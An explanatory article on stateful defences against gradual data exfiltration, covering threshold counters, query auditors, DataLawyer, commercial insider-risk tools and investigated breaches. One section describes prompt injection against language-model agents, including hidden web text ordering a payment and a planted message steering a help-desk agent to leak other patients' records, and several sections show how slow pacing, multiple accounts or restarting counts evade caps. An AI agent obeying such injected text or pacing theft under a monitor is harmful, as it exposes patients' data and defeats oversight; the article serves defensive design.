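# Stateful Monitors Against Gradual Data Exfiltration: Access Counters, Query Auditors and Their Limits Compared with Information-Flow Control

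## What is gradual exfiltration, and which defences watch for it?

Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of the system or group allowed to hold it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition, which OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) repeats in a glossary for open-source developers, covers only transfers "from a system". We include groups because data can leave a group without leaving the computer, for instance when one software agent passes a file to another that isn't authorised to have it. Gradual exfiltration is spread over many operations, such as opening a record, running a query or sending a message, each of which the system would allow on its own.

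A hospital might hold 50,000 patient records and run its help desk through one account, used by either a person or a software agent. Any patient may call, so the account can open any record, but on an ordinary day it needs about 25. The records are the sensitive items, the units that a monitor protects and counts. The account is the principal, the party to which the system attributes each operation. A sink is a destination the data could reach, such as an outside email address, a web server or another agent.

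Someone who exported all 50,000 records in one command would stand out. But a check that tests only whether an account may open a given record would not detect someone who opened the records one by one, because each request is allowed.

Better rules for judging single operations do not help against gradual exfiltration, because they ignore earlier operations. Let oₜ be the operation at step *t* and dₜ the decision on it. A stateless check computes dₜ = f(oₜ), using only the present operation. If one account has opened 10 records today and another has opened 10,000, and both make the same next request, f gets the same input, so any f must return the same decision. A stateful check computes dₜ = f(oₜ, hₜ₋₁), where h is a record of earlier operations, so it can treat the two accounts differently. A stateless check can still cap the size of one operation, for example by rejecting any query that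 returns more than 100 records, but it cannot cap the total across many operations.

A monitor that remembers past accesses still needs a rule for what total is too large. Copying the hospital's whole database in a month of 20 working days means taking 2,500 records a day, a hundred times the ordinary load. But an honest employee who opens 25 records a day could still see the records of up to 6,250 different patients in 250 working days, an eighth of the database. A total therefore means little unless it covers a stated period and is compared with what the job requires.

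### The aggregation problem

Database researchers met this difficulty in classified government systems in the 1980s. They called it the aggregation problem, in which a collection of items needs a higher classification than any item in it. In *Views for Multilevel Database Security*, Denning, Akl and colleagues (1987) proposed handling this and several related problems with views, which are predefined queries that give a user one slice of a database. The National Computer Security Center, a US government body that set criteria for trusted computer systems, published a survey of the problem by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues in *NCSC Technical Report* 005 (1996).

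The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified as a whole although each entry is unclassified. Ashby and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the agency is protecting. It may be the total headcount, the size of each department, the names of special employees or the existence of certain skills, and each would call for a different rule. Their second case is a list of US Army organisations, with each entry harmless on its own. If the secret is the Army's fighting capability, the combat units on the list reveal it, but a count of the communications units might do so too. They also describe a network operator's outage reports. Knowing about one or two broken circuits does not help an attacker, but the full list may show that the network currently depends on a single link.

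The survey distinguishes two problems that had both been called aggregation. In a data association, two different facts become sensitive when joined, as when an employee's name and a salary figure are each public but the link between them is secret. In cardinal aggregation, the items are all of one kind and only their number matters, as with the telephone book. Designers can control data associations by storing the pairing separately and labelling it as sensitive. For cardinal aggregation, Ashby and colleagues found that effective mechanisms still needed research. Some researchers, understandably, considered such policies fundamentally unsound. A limit of *n* entries implies that *n* are harmless and *n* + 1 are secret, though nothing about the last entry itself justifies the change.

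The remedies of the time each had a drawback. An agency could classify every entry at the level of the whole book, which protected the collection but shut out everyone who needed a single number. It could have an operator give out single numbers to callers who knew whom they wanted, which worked until there were too many calls. It could offer views that showed only a few entries per query, but ordinary views keep no record of what a user has already seen, so a user could assemble the collection from many small queries. The survey concludes that complete protection requires tracking which items each user has seen and using that record to decide on the next request. It credits Motro, Marks and Jajodia with a 1994 proposal of that kind, which set a threshold on what each user may see. Their proposal is the direct ancestor of the threshold monitor, which counts distinct sensitive items per principal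 and refuses once the count reaches a fixed number.

Tracking what each account has read once seemed infeasible, but it is now practical for whole records. In a hospital with 50,000 patients, using one bit per patient to mark whether an account has read that patient's record takes about 6 kilobytes per account.

If ten telephone numbers really are harmless, a limit of ten completely protects the secret in the telephone book. But each of the hospital's patient records is sensitive by itself, so a thief who gets ten has already harmed ten people, and a threshold can only limit the size of the loss.

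### Memory, timing and position

A system that keeps extensive logs still makes stateless decisions if the component that decides on each request doesn't check them first. Many organisations log every database query, but no person or program reads the log until something has gone wrong.

An in-loop monitor sees each operation before it takes effect and can refuse it, while after-the-fact monitoring reads the log later and raises an alarm. The in-loop approach goes back to a US government study by James Anderson in the early 1970s. According to *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, that study introduced the reference monitor, a part of the operating system that rules on every access and is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Ashby and colleagues were sceptical of after-the-fact monitoring as a defence against aggregation.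 They objected that it detects but does not prevent, that the tools of 1996 were slow and awkward, that an administrator was unlikely to notice a collection that was not obvious, and that patient collecting would not show up as abnormal at all. The tools have improved since then, but the first objection applies however good they are. If the help-desk account opens 2,500 records each working day and someone reviews the log once a week, 12,500 records are already gone by the time of the review.

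Access and egress are also easy to confuse. Access means opening a record, while egress means sending the record, or something made from it, to a sink. An access monitor counts what a principal could have taken, including the records an honest employee reads for work. An egress monitor provides stronger evidence, since few help-desk tasks require mailing records to strangers, but it covers only the exits where it is installed and only the content it can recognise. Neither can replace the other. An egress monitor won't detect a clerk photographing the screen, and an access monitor that records 25 openings in a day can't show whether the clerk copied those records.

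### Four kinds of defence

Data-loss prevention (DLP) works mostly where data leaves an organisation. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* follows NIST in describing it as strategies and programs that detect and prevent the unauthorised use and transmission of sensitive data. The tools run at the edge of the network, on employees' computers or inside cloud services. They recognise sensitive content by its format, such as that of a card number, or by comparing it with stored fingerprints of known documents, and they can block an email, an upload, a print job or a copy to a memory stick. Simple DLP rules check each message separately, while others keep a count. Both kinds must recognise the content as sensitive, so data that is encrypted or in an unfamiliar format is not counted.

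Database activity monitoring works closer to the data. It observes the queries that reach a database and the accounts that run them, using network traffic, a sensor on the database server or the database's own logs. It compares this activity with fixed rules or a baseline of normal behaviour. Most of these products began as alarm systems, and some can now also block queries. Their weakness is in attributing queries to individuals, because many business applications send all their users' work through a few shared connections. Hundreds of employees can then appear in the database as one service account, and the total for that account does not show how much any one of them retrieved.

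US federal guidance recommends similar measures against database mining. The control reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-23* lists limits on the number and frequency of queries, and notices to staff when queries look atypical. The limits are described only as increasing the work an outsider must do to determine the database's contents, and a patient adversary may be willing to do that work.

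A query auditor refuses a database query if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a protected value. *Secure Databases* (1979) describes the problem using two sets: UNKNOWN, the data elements that a user must not learn, and KNOWN, the elements that the user already has, perhaps from earlier queries. Each answer enlarges KNOWN, and security fails as soon as the two sets share an element. Suppose the hospital lets a researcher see only totals. The total cost of treating a ward of twelve patients doesn't reveal any one patient's bill, and neither does the total for eleven of them, but the difference between the two is the twelfth patient's bill. A counter of opened records would register nothing, because the researcher opened none. An auditor works in-loop and with memory, and it tracks the set of facts that follow from the answers, which may be much larger than the set of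 answers.

Per-flow information-flow control, or flow control for short, attaches labels that travel with the data. The system allows or refuses each flow by comparing the data's label with the destination's. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* distinguishes this from access control because flow control governs where information may travel rather than who may read it. In NIST's example, an object labelled Secret may flow to a destination labelled Secret, but an object labelled Top Secret may not.

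This comparison uses no running total, so the first record and the fifty-thousandth get the same verdict. That lets slow theft get past other stateless checks, but not past a strict label. If patient records carry a label that excludes outside addresses, not even one record may be sent there, and a thief gains nothing by going slowly. Labels do retain some history, since a program that reads a restricted file passes the restriction on to what it writes, but they record what kind of data went in and not how much.

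The total matters again wherever the rules allow an exception. Most organisations must release some restricted data to someone, and *Multilevel Security* notes that even in the military scheme, where information may flow only upwards, an authorised person can declassify it. Declassification is a deliberate, authorised release of data to a recipient whom its label would otherwise exclude. If the hospital's help desk may send a patient's record to that patient's insurer on request, flow control approves each release individually, and another mechanism has to detect that there have been 10,000 of them. Similarly, the help desk has the right labels to open every record, so flow control allows all 50,000 openings and acts only when the data starts to move.

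### When the account belongs to a language-model agent

A language model produces text and cannot open a patient record by itself. An agent is a language model joined to a program that acts on its output. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent handles a request. The user writes the request, and a client program looks up the available tools, such as a database search or an email function. The client sends the request and the list of tools to the model, which replies with a plan that names a tool and the input to give it. The client runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. These steps may repeat many times before the user gets an answer.

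The client carries out every call, so it is a natural place for an in-loop monitor, but it is also where outside text gets in. A tool's result goes into the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. In prompt injection, untrusted content exploits this to override the instructions that the agent should follow. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent summarises a web page of product reviews, and hidden text on the page claims that the user has authorised a payment and tells the agent to make it. In another, an email search returns a message that instructs the agent to delete a project folder.

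Neither example involves theft, but an attacker could steal data the same way. At the hospital, a message to the help desk could contain instructions to look up other patients and include their details in the reply. The agent would use its own valid account and tools it is meant to use, so the attacker would need no password. Honest employees provide some protection against such requests because they may find them strange. Software can also work faster than a person. To open 2,500 records in an eight-hour day, a person would have to open one every eleven or twelve seconds without a break, which is slow for software.

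To defend against injection, Zhang and colleagues propose logging and inspecting the text itself for commands inside what should be plain data, unexpected fields in a tool's output and recent changes to a retrieved document. These checks look for the cause, and they depend on recognising a hostile instruction however it is worded. A threshold monitor at the client instead counts the patients whose records the agent has opened, so its count is the same whether the instruction came from a planted email, a dishonest clerk or a software fault.

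## How does a monitor count distinct sensitive accesses and block at a threshold?

Suppose the hospital decides that its help-desk account may open the records of at most 1,000 different patients in any 30 days. A threshold monitor enforces this with a stored set of patients, S, for each account and a cap, T, which is 1,000 here. It handles every request in five steps:

1. Attribute the request to a principal and fetch that principal's set S.
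2. Find R, the set of sensitive items that the request would touch.
3. Join the two into S ∪ R, in which each item appears only once.
4. If S ∪ R has more than T members, refuse the request and leave S unchanged.
5. Otherwise store S ∪ R as the new S and forward the request to the database.

An account that has already opened 990 patients' records might request a list of 15. If 7 of the 15 are new, the monitor forwards the request because the total would be 997. If 12 are new, the total would be 1,002, so the monitor refuses the whole list. An account that has reached the cap can still reopen the records of any of its 1,000 patients, since those requests add nothing to S.

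The monitor should store the new set before it forwards the request. A crash between the two steps then leaves the count slightly too high, whereas the opposite order could leave released records uncounted.

### What counts as one access

The monitor counts distinct patients because the number of requests is a poor measure of how much data has been taken. A clerk who opens one record twenty times while sorting out a bill has only one patient's data, while a single request can fetch 500 records. In *Managing Premium Data*, Upadhyaya (2015) studied the same problem in data markets, where a buyer may pay for the same row several times through repeated calls to a seller's interface. Charging once per row cut buyers' costs by a factor of 10 to 99 in the thesis's experiments. A security monitor that counted repeats could overstate an honest user's total by as much.

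To count each item once, the monitor needs a stable identifier for it. If the billing and laboratory tables each have a row for patient 4,071, the monitor has to map both rows to that patient.

The count also depends on what "touch" means in step 2. Suppose someone asks how many patients over 80 had a fall last year. The database may scan all 50,000 records, find 600 that match, and return a single number. If the monitor counted every scanned record, one legitimate search would exhaust the cap. If it counted only the patient records in the answer, it would count none. Many designs therefore count the 600 rows that contributed to the answer, which database researchers call its provenance or lineage. This is also a compromise. It overcounts here, because the person asking has not learned 600 medical histories, and it undercounts a search that finds nobody, because the empty answer is informative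 but has no contributing rows. A query auditor works out what can be inferred from such answers. For a help desk that opens whole records one at a time, the contributing records are the same as the returned ones, so this problem does not arise.

When a request names a patient, the monitor can find R by reading the request. With a database query, it may have to run the query first. *The Power of Data Use Management in Action* (Upadhyaya, Anderson and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated a prototype that runs each query inside a database transaction, withholds the result, logs what the query used and checks the rules. If the query breaks a rule, the prototype undoes the transaction, and otherwise it releases the result. This works for reading because nobody outside sees the result until its release. It would not work for an email, which no one can recall after sending, so an egress monitor must find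 the sensitive items in a message before it is sent.

Steps 3 to 5 must also be atomic, so that no other request from the same account can come between the check and the update. Suppose the account stands at 999 and two requests arrive together, each for a different new patient. If the monitor checks both before it stores either, each check gives a total of 1,000, both requests pass, and the account ends at 1,001. The overshoot can grow with the number of simultaneous requests, so it matters more for software that makes many calls in parallel than for a clerk at a screen. A database transaction prevents the overshoot only if the database makes simultaneous transactions behave as though they ran one after another, and many databases use a weaker setting by default. A monitor that runs on several servers also needs one shared set per account, because separate sets would give the account a separate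 cap on each server.

### Storing the set

According to Upadhyaya's thesis, a seller who remembers every past purchase needs storage that grows with the size of the data and the number of calls. A strict cap avoids most of this growth because the monitor never lets S exceed T members. If T is 1,000 and each identifier is eight bytes, the identifiers in S take at most 8 kilobytes, whether the database holds 50,000 records or five billion.

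Approximate counters use even less memory. The best known, HyperLogLog, uses a hash function to turn each identifier into a number that looks random, then sorts these numbers into groups. For each group it stores only the length of the longest run of leading zeros so far. Long runs are rare, so they indicate that the counter has processed many different identifiers. Repeated identifiers don't affect the count because the same identifier always produces the same number. With 2,048 groups, the counter uses about 1.5 kilobytes and has a typical error of about 2%, even for counts in the billions.

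HyperLogLog is a poor choice for the hospital. It would save less than 7 kilobytes per account, and with a 2% error, a cap of 1,000 would usually take effect between 960 and 1,040. HyperLogLog also cannot list the items it has counted, so after a theft the hospital would not know which patients to notify. The error estimate assumes that hash values are effectively random, so a monitor that faces an adversary needs a secret key in its hash function. Approximate counters make more sense for monitors that never block requests and have to keep counting far past any threshold.

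The monitor also needs a rule for when to remove patients from S. With a fixed window, it empties S at set times, such as the first of each month. This is simple, but an account can reach the cap at the end of one month and again at the start of the next, taking 2,000 records within a day or two. A rolling window has no reset. The monitor stores the time of the account's latest access to each patient and counts only those from the last 30 days. The timestamps raise the memory to about 16 kilobytes per account. HyperLogLog no longer saves memory here because it cannot remove single items. It would need a separate counter for each of the 30 days, or about 45 kilobytes in total, and the monitor would have to merge them at every check.

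In both designs, the monitor eventually stops counting records that a thief may still have. A patient whose record the account opened 31 days ago no longer counts towards the cap. A lifetime cap of 1,000 patients would close this gap, but an honest clerk who helps 25 new patients a day would reach it in 40 working days.

### DataLawyer, a monitor for SQL databases

DataLawyer is a research system that can enforce such caps, along with many other rules, on an ordinary relational database. Upadhyaya, Balazinska and Suciu describe it in *Automatic Enforcement of Data Use Policies with DataLawyer*. They designed it for companies that buy data and must obey the seller's terms of use, some of which limit total use over time. For example, the free tier of Microsoft Translator allowed two million characters of results a month. DataLawyer sits between the users and the database and checks each query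 against the terms before letting it go ahead.

For this it keeps a usage log with three tables. *Users* holds who ran each query and when, *Schema* holds which columns the query used, and *Provenance* holds the input rows that contributed to each row of the answer. A policy is itself an SQL query over the log and the data, and it searches for violations. If it returns nothing, the user has complied. If it returns anything, DataLawyer rejects the user's query and displays an error message. In this language the hospital's cap could read:

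```sql
SELECT DISTINCT 'Over 1,000 patients in 30 days'
FROM Users u, Provenance p, Clock c
WHERE u.ts = p.ts
  AND p.irid = 'patients'
  AND u.ts > c.ts - 2592000
GROUP BY u.uid
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT p.itid) > 1000
```

Here *ts* is a time in seconds, *uid* is the user, *irid* is the table, *itid* is the row, and *Clock* supplies the current time. 2,592,000 is the number of seconds in 30 days, and DISTINCT in the last line counts each patient once.

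When a query arrives, DataLawyer provisionally adds its entries to the log and runs every policy on the enlarged log. It then either keeps the entries and lets the query proceed, or removes them and rejects the query. The basic version of the algorithm does all of this within one transaction, which corresponds to the atomic step above. A rejected query therefore leaves nothing in the usage log. Upadhyaya and colleagues list as a limitation that their policies can only accept or reject and cannot, for instance, create a log entry when a violation occurs. This is a loss for security, because somebody should look at an account that keeps hitting its cap. The 2013 prototype did store violations for later auditing.

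A direct implementation can be 10 to 100 times slower than the user's own query, and it gets slower as the log grows. DataLawyer reduces this delay mainly through log compaction, which deletes entries that cannot affect a future decision under the current policies. If the hospital's cap were the only policy, the system could discard all entries older than 30 days and all queries that did not involve patients. For repeated openings of one record, it would need to keep only the latest. Finding the smallest sufficient log is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and the system uses shortcuts that sometimes keep more entries than necessary.

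Because compaction may have deleted entries that a new policy would need, DataLawyer starts each new policy's history when an administrator adds it. A hospital that added a stricter cap after becoming suspicious of an account would therefore start counting from zero.

DataLawyer reduces the work further in two ways. It first checks the parts of a policy that are quick to evaluate and stops as soon as they rule out a violation. For example, if a cap applies only to the help desk and a surgeon sends the query, the system can rule out a violation from the *Users* table without computing provenance. It also merges policies that differ only in their constants into one policy with a table of values. In a test with a policy that was quick to evaluate, checking time stayed constant as the number of such policies rose from 10 to 1,000, but grew in proportion without merging. This suggests that a hospital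 could give each employee a personal cap with little extra checking time.

The experiments ran on a single machine, using 21 gigabytes of intensive-care data from a collection covering more than 33,000 patients. The researchers tested four queries, which took between 0.25 milliseconds and about 1.8 seconds, under six policies. They ran the queries once as a user the policies covered and once as a user they did not. In one case with the uncovered user, the optimised system added 14 milliseconds to the longest query. The unoptimised version added more than 2.7 seconds after ten queries.

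The paper's headline figure, an overhead of a few per cent, applies only when DataLawyer can quickly establish that a policy is irrelevant. For the covered user, policies that needed provenance generally at least doubled the running time, because computing provenance usually takes longer than answering the query. On slow queries, the overhead reached two to three times the query's own time. The hospital's cap counts patients through provenance, so it belongs to this slower group. The tests used time windows of between 200 milliseconds and three seconds, so they do not directly show how the system would perform with a 30-day window. A long window may still be practical, since a distinct count needs only one entry per user and patient however long the window is. For harder policies, the researchers suggest a quick approximate test that passes most queries and sends doubtful ones to an exact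 check. An approximate counter might serve as that first test.

Upadhyaya and colleagues designed DataLawyer to help honest users follow complicated terms, not to stop data theft. They write that a malicious user with some patience could extract all the data without breaking any policy.

### Google's data access budget

Ads Data Hub is a Google service in which advertisers query data about the people who saw their advertisements and receive only totals. Google's *Privacy checks* describes a data access budget that limits how many times a customer can access a given piece of data. This budget keeps a separate count for each piece of data and includes repeated accesses, whereas a threshold monitor keeps one count per account and ignores repeats.

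According to Google's reference page *customers.adsDataCustomers.getDataAccessBudget*, customers can look up whether the budget for each of the past 366 days of data is at a normal level, nearly exhausted or exhausted. Once a day's budget runs out, queries that involve that day may fail. An advertiser who queries every day of the year once uses little of any day's budget but gets answers covering the whole year. One who runs a report every morning on the previous 30 days queries each day 30 times, and Google's *Noise injection* warns that overlapping reports can make customers lose access to the dates they query most. Google advises customers to save their results, split long periods into ranges that do not overlap, and develop queries on sandbox data, which uses no budget.

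This design fits a service that releases only totals. Most Ads Data Hub results must cover at least 50 users, so one answer reveals little about any individual, and the risk comes from comparing many answers about the same people. Google also has a mode that compares new results with a customer's earlier ones and removes, for instance, a row that differs from an earlier row by a single user. That check resembles query auditing more than counting. A budget of this kind would not protect the hospital's individual records, because a thief needs to open each record only once.

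### How long a cap delays a thief

If the hospital's only limit is 100 records per account per day, an account that takes 90 a day never reaches the limit and copies all 50,000 records in 556 days. If the hospital adds the rolling cap of 1,000 patients in 30 days, the same account has 990 records after 11 days, and the monitor stops it on day 12. But an account that takes 33 a day never has more than 990 in any 30 days, so the monitor cannot stop it from copying all the records in 1,516 days, a little over four years.

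The general bound follows from dividing the theft into consecutive periods of length W, the monitor's window. In each period the account can add at most T new items. To collect N items it therefore needs at least N / T periods, the last of which may be incomplete, and the total time is at least about

N × W / T.

For the hospital this is 50,000 × 30 / 1,000, or 1,500 days. The figure is approximate because the account could take a full 1,000 at the start of each period, so it would have to wait 30 days only 49 times, or 1,470 days in total. With fixed windows the minimum falls to about 1,440 days, since the first batch can come just before a reset.

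Lowering T lengthens the delay, but the cap has to leave room for ordinary work. If the help desk's work requires the records of 25 new patients a day, seven days a week, it opens 750 different records in 30 days. A thief who used the account at that pace would need 2,000 days, and no cap that lets the help desk do its job could detect the theft from the total. The hospital's cap of 1,000 is a third higher than the ordinary load, which cuts the time to 1,500 days. Doubling the cap to avoid interfering with busy months would halve the delay to 750 days.

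The time needed to copy the whole database overstates the cap's protection, because few thieves need all of it. A thief who wants any 1,000 records can copy them on the first day if there is no daily limit. If nobody notices for 200 days, the thief can take seven batches of 1,000, so the cap limits the loss to 7,000 patients, far fewer than the full 50,000. But this benefit depends on somebody discovering the theft by other means. The breach investigations in the next section cover how long that takes in practice.

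### Several accounts, or a count that restarts

The bound holds for one account with one continuous count. A thief who controls *k* accounts, each with its own cap, can take different records through each, which reduces the minimum time to about N × W / (k × T). Ten accounts reduce the hospital's 1,500 days to about 150, and fifty can take all 50,000 records within a single window. If each of the hospital's 2,000 employees has a cap of 1,000, their combined allowance for 30 days is two million openings, forty times the number of records.

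A count that restarts has the same effect. Some systems keep their counts in the login session, which conveniently frees the memory when the user logs out. If each new session begins at zero and an account starts *s* sessions in a window, the allowance is s × T. A cap of 1,000 per session, with two sessions a day, permits 2,000 records a day and so the whole database in 25 days. Using several accounts multiplies this allowance by the number of accounts. DLP rules that block any email with ten or more card numbers are an extreme case, since their count restarts with every message.

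The guarantee therefore depends on the monitor attaching its count to something an adversary cannot easily create or renew, such as an employee whose identity the hospital has verified. Sessions, network addresses and access keys are usually poor choices. A software agent's accesses should count toward the total of the person or service that started it, since otherwise each new copy of the agent would get a new allowance.

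Designers can also directly limit how many accounts can query the data. One of DataLawyer's example policies allows at most ten different users from a group called *Students* to query patient data in any 14 days. If each user also has a cap of T over the same period, the group's total cannot exceed 10 × T, however many students have accounts. A single count for all accounts would be stricter, but the staff of a large hospital may together see a large share of all patients in a month, so the cap would have to be very high.

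Sharing an account causes the reverse problem. If 40 clerks use one login and each opens 25 different records a day for legitimate work, their work requires 30,000 openings in 30 days. The cap must exceed that figure, so a dishonest clerk could take hundreds of extra records a month without standing out.

### The cost of stopping honest staff

Suppose a monitor covers 2,000 employees and wrongly blocks each of them on 0.1% of working days. That is two wrongful blocks a day, or about 500 in a year of 250 working days. If the monitor also catches one real thief that year, about one block in 500 is justified. If the errors are independent, 22% of the staff would be wrongly blocked at least once during the year. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would still leave 50 wrongful blocks a year.

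Ordinary variation probably causes few of these errors, because busy and quiet days largely cancel out over a month. Unusual tasks are a more likely cause. If a manufacturer recalls an implant and a clerk has to contact 3,000 patients, the clerk's count looks the same as a thief's. The hospital can raise that clerk's cap for a few weeks, but someone has to remember to do this before the work begins.

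Clear explanations make a wrongful block less disruptive. In the demonstration by Upadhyaya and colleagues, a user whose query failed could see which policy it had violated and suggestions such as trying again later. The user could also see the evidence for the violation if the policy's writer allowed it.

In a hospital, a block can also be dangerous, such as when a doctor needs to know an unfamiliar patient's allergies in an emergency. Many clinical systems therefore have an override, often called "break glass", that lets the doctor open the record after giving a reason. Staff review these cases later. For anyone who can override it, the cap flags further accesses but doesn't prevent them, so the time bound no longer applies unless overrides are also limited.

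### Learned baselines and alerts

A fixed cap has to allow for the busiest honest person in a role, so it is loose for everyone else. A clerk who normally opens five records a day could open 30 a day without reaching a cap of 1,000 in 30 days. A learned baseline instead compares each person's activity with their own past behaviour or that of similar colleagues.

Microsoft sells a system of this kind in Purview, its collection of data-security products. *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes a feature called cumulative exfiltration detection. Machine-learning models compare how much data a person has moved out, across several types of activity, with what is normal for the organisation's users over the past 30 days. One of Microsoft's examples is an employee who is about to leave and slowly takes data over several days, without doing anything unusual enough on any one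 day to cause an alert. The system can also compare people with three kinds of peers: those who use similar SharePoint sites (shared document stores), are close to them in the organisation's hierarchy, or have similar job titles.

The result is a risk score, which may lead to an alert. The score is higher when the activity involves content the organisation has marked as a priority. The models count only the kinds of activity that administrators have selected, so data leaving by an unselected route adds nothing to the total. Microsoft's *Insider risk management limits* gives a lookback period of 10 days for Exchange Online, its email service, and 90 days for other signals. Microsoft is extending the product to AI agents, with separate indicators and a separate risk score.

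Microsoft offers a second stateful check that considers the order of events as well as their volume. It looks for sequences such as downloading files, renaming them, sending them out and deleting the copies. A short sequence like this can be suspicious even when it involves too few files to reach a cap.

Baselines adapt to each role, but without a fixed T, they can't guarantee a minimum time for the theft. Someone whose total stays within their peers' normal range triggers no alert, and a gradual increase can raise a baseline built from a person's own history. Comparison with peers reduces this drift if most of the peers are honest, but it creates new errors because a specialist with an unusual job may have no real peers. An organisation can get some of both benefits by using a learned baseline for alerts and a fixed cap above it.

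A monitor that only raises alerts can make more errors than one that blocks, since a false alert takes up an analyst's time but does not interrupt anyone's work. However, a team that dismisses 499 false alerts for every real one may not look closely at the real one. Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management cumulative exfiltration tuning* announced a change intended to reduce unnecessary alerts from this detector, and the product's dashboard shows what share of the alerts analysts have dealt with were confirmed.

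If a monitor only raises an alert at T items, and the account keeps taking *v* items a day until someone responds *d* days later, the total loss is about T + v × d. Blocking stops the account at T until old items leave the window. A three-day delay adds 270 records to the loss if a person takes 90 a day, and 7,500 if software takes 2,500 a day, so the case for blocking is stronger for faster accounts.

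The hospital could use both, with an alert at 800 patients in 30 days and a block at 1,000. The account that takes 90 a day would then trigger an alert on day 9, three days before the block. The account that takes 33 a day, which the block never stops, would trigger an alert on day 25. The help desk's legitimate total is already about 750, so a busy month would occasionally trigger a false alert that someone would have to check.

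## What do investigated data breaches show about monitors that count?

How much a thief can take under a cap depends on how long the theft goes unnoticed. In four breaches that public authorities investigated, it went unnoticed for 76 days, about seven months, at least 26 months and about four years. Each organisation had some monitoring at the time. The tools that the investigators describe inspected network traffic, monitored selected tables or checked for unusual volumes. None counted distinct records per account, so the cases are direct evidence only about other kinds of monitor. The estimates below of what a per-account cap would have done are not the investigators' own.

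### Equifax and Marriott: monitors with partial coverage

Equifax is an American company that sells reports on people's borrowing histories. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, reconstructs the company's 2017 breach from its documents, its consultant's analysis and interviews with its staff. The attackers got in through a website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports, and they began extracting data on 13 May. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords that gave them access to 48 databases unrelated to the website, in addition to its own three. They ran about 9,000 queries and extracted the results in small increments, over encrypted connections that looked like ordinary web traffic. They obtained data on at least 145.5 million people in the United States.

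Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for malicious activity, but it could not read encrypted traffic without a valid digital certificate. According to GAO, the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018) puts the device's inactivity at 19 months. Encrypted traffic went uninspected until 29 July, when an administrator renewed the certificate during routine checks and then noticed system commands that were not part of normal operations. Equifax blocked several internet addresses and took the website offline the next day. Once inspection resumed, it helped end the theft almost immediately, although the administrator was alerted by the kind of command rather than by a running total.

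According to GAO, Equifax officials identified other weaknesses besides the certificate. The databases were not isolated from one another, and nothing restricted how often an account could query them. The officials said that 9,000 queries were many more than normal operations would need. According to the House committee, the queries found unencrypted personal data 265 times.

Equifax also struggled to work out how many people the theft affected. Its staff re-ran the attackers' queries on a separate system, matched incomplete records against the main credit files and removed duplicates. Their first estimate of 143 million omitted about 2.5 million people because they had wrongly concluded that one query returned nothing. In March 2018 the company identified another 2.4 million people whose names and partial driving-licence details were stolen, and by August it still did not know how many of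 them were already in the total. A threshold monitor would have to match records and remove duplicates in this way before releasing each answer.

In 2014, an attacker broke into the systems of Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott later bought. The breach involved 339 million guest records and went undetected until September 2018. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Marriott £18.4 million. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary of the regulator's account, the attacker collected login credentials, used the compromised accounts to run commands on the reservation database, and exported personal data to files, "potentially" in order to copy them. *Marriott penalty notice*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, dates a series of these exports to between April 2015 and May 2016.

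A product called Guardium monitored the reservation database, but its alerts covered only certain tables that held payment-card details. The attacker triggered an alert on 7 September 2018. Accenture, which managed the database, told Marriott the next day, and Marriott began its response. Exports from other tables could not have triggered the alert, however large they were. Clifford Chance's *UK Information Commissioner Marriott GDPR penalty* (2020) lists the four failures that the ICO identified: too little monitoring of privileged accounts, too little monitoring of databases, weak controls on critical systems and a lack of encryption. Privileged accounts have wide powers over a system, so a monitor that exempts them misses the accounts that can take the most data.

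### Desjardins: colleagues had already moved the data

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Desjardins' compliance with PIPEDA following a breach of personal information* (2020) found that an employee in the marketing department of Desjardins, a Canadian group of credit unions, stole data for at least 26 months, between March 2017 and May 2019. The breach affected nearly 9.7 million people. The stolen data included social insurance numbers and transaction histories, and 3.9 million of the files were inactive, some for decades.

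Desjardins kept the data in two warehouses (large databases for analysis), one for banking and one for credit. The thief had no right to read the confidential part of the banking warehouse, but some of his colleagues did, and they copied data from it into shared-drive folders that the whole department could open. Other colleagues transferred data every month from the credit warehouse to the same drive. The thief used scripts to compile this data, moved it to his work computer and copied it to USB keys.

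Desjardins was introducing DLP tools during the theft. It began monitoring email in 2018 and activated web filtering in 2019, but nothing prevented employees from using their own USB keys, which an internal study had already identified as a high risk for data loss. Desjardins also kept event logs, but its staff analysed them only after someone reported an incident, and it had no system that compared each user's behaviour with a normal pattern. The police in Laval, a city near Montreal, found evidence of the theft during a separate investigation and told the company.

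The Privacy Commissioner concluded that better use of these tools could have prevented or reduced the breach, and that an organisation with so much sensitive data needs active monitoring. The report also criticises a size threshold in the restricted environment that Desjardins built after the breach for analysing bulk data. File transfers below a certain size needed no approval, and the limit applied to single transfers, with no running total. The Commissioner asked the company to show within six months that it also monitored requests below that size. Desjardins changed the rule so that approval depends on how sensitive the information is.

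### Coupang: one threshold for very different pages

Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, suffered a data breach from April to November 2025 (Vimal, 2026, *South Korea issues Won624.68bn fine on Coupang over data breach*). The suspect is a former employee who had helped build the company's login system. He allegedly stole a signing key, the secret code the system uses to mark a pass as genuine. The science ministry found that he used the key to forge a pass that got through the company's gateway without a normal login (Lee, 2026, *Coupang breach tied to stolen key, forged 'electronic pass,' South Korea finds*). Coupang had not cancelled the key when he left.

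Coupang monitored for abnormal traffic, but South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that it used the same threshold for pages containing personal information as for ordinary product pages. Hwang, in DigitalToday, quotes the commission's chairperson as saying that Coupang therefore failed to detect a sharp rise in traffic during the attack. Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine* reports the findings slightly differently, saying that Coupang detected excessive abnormal traffic and repeated unauthorised attempts but did not recognise what they meant. In either case, the monitoring did not end the breach. The attacker sent a threatening email, and a customer reported a suspicious message to the company on 16 November.

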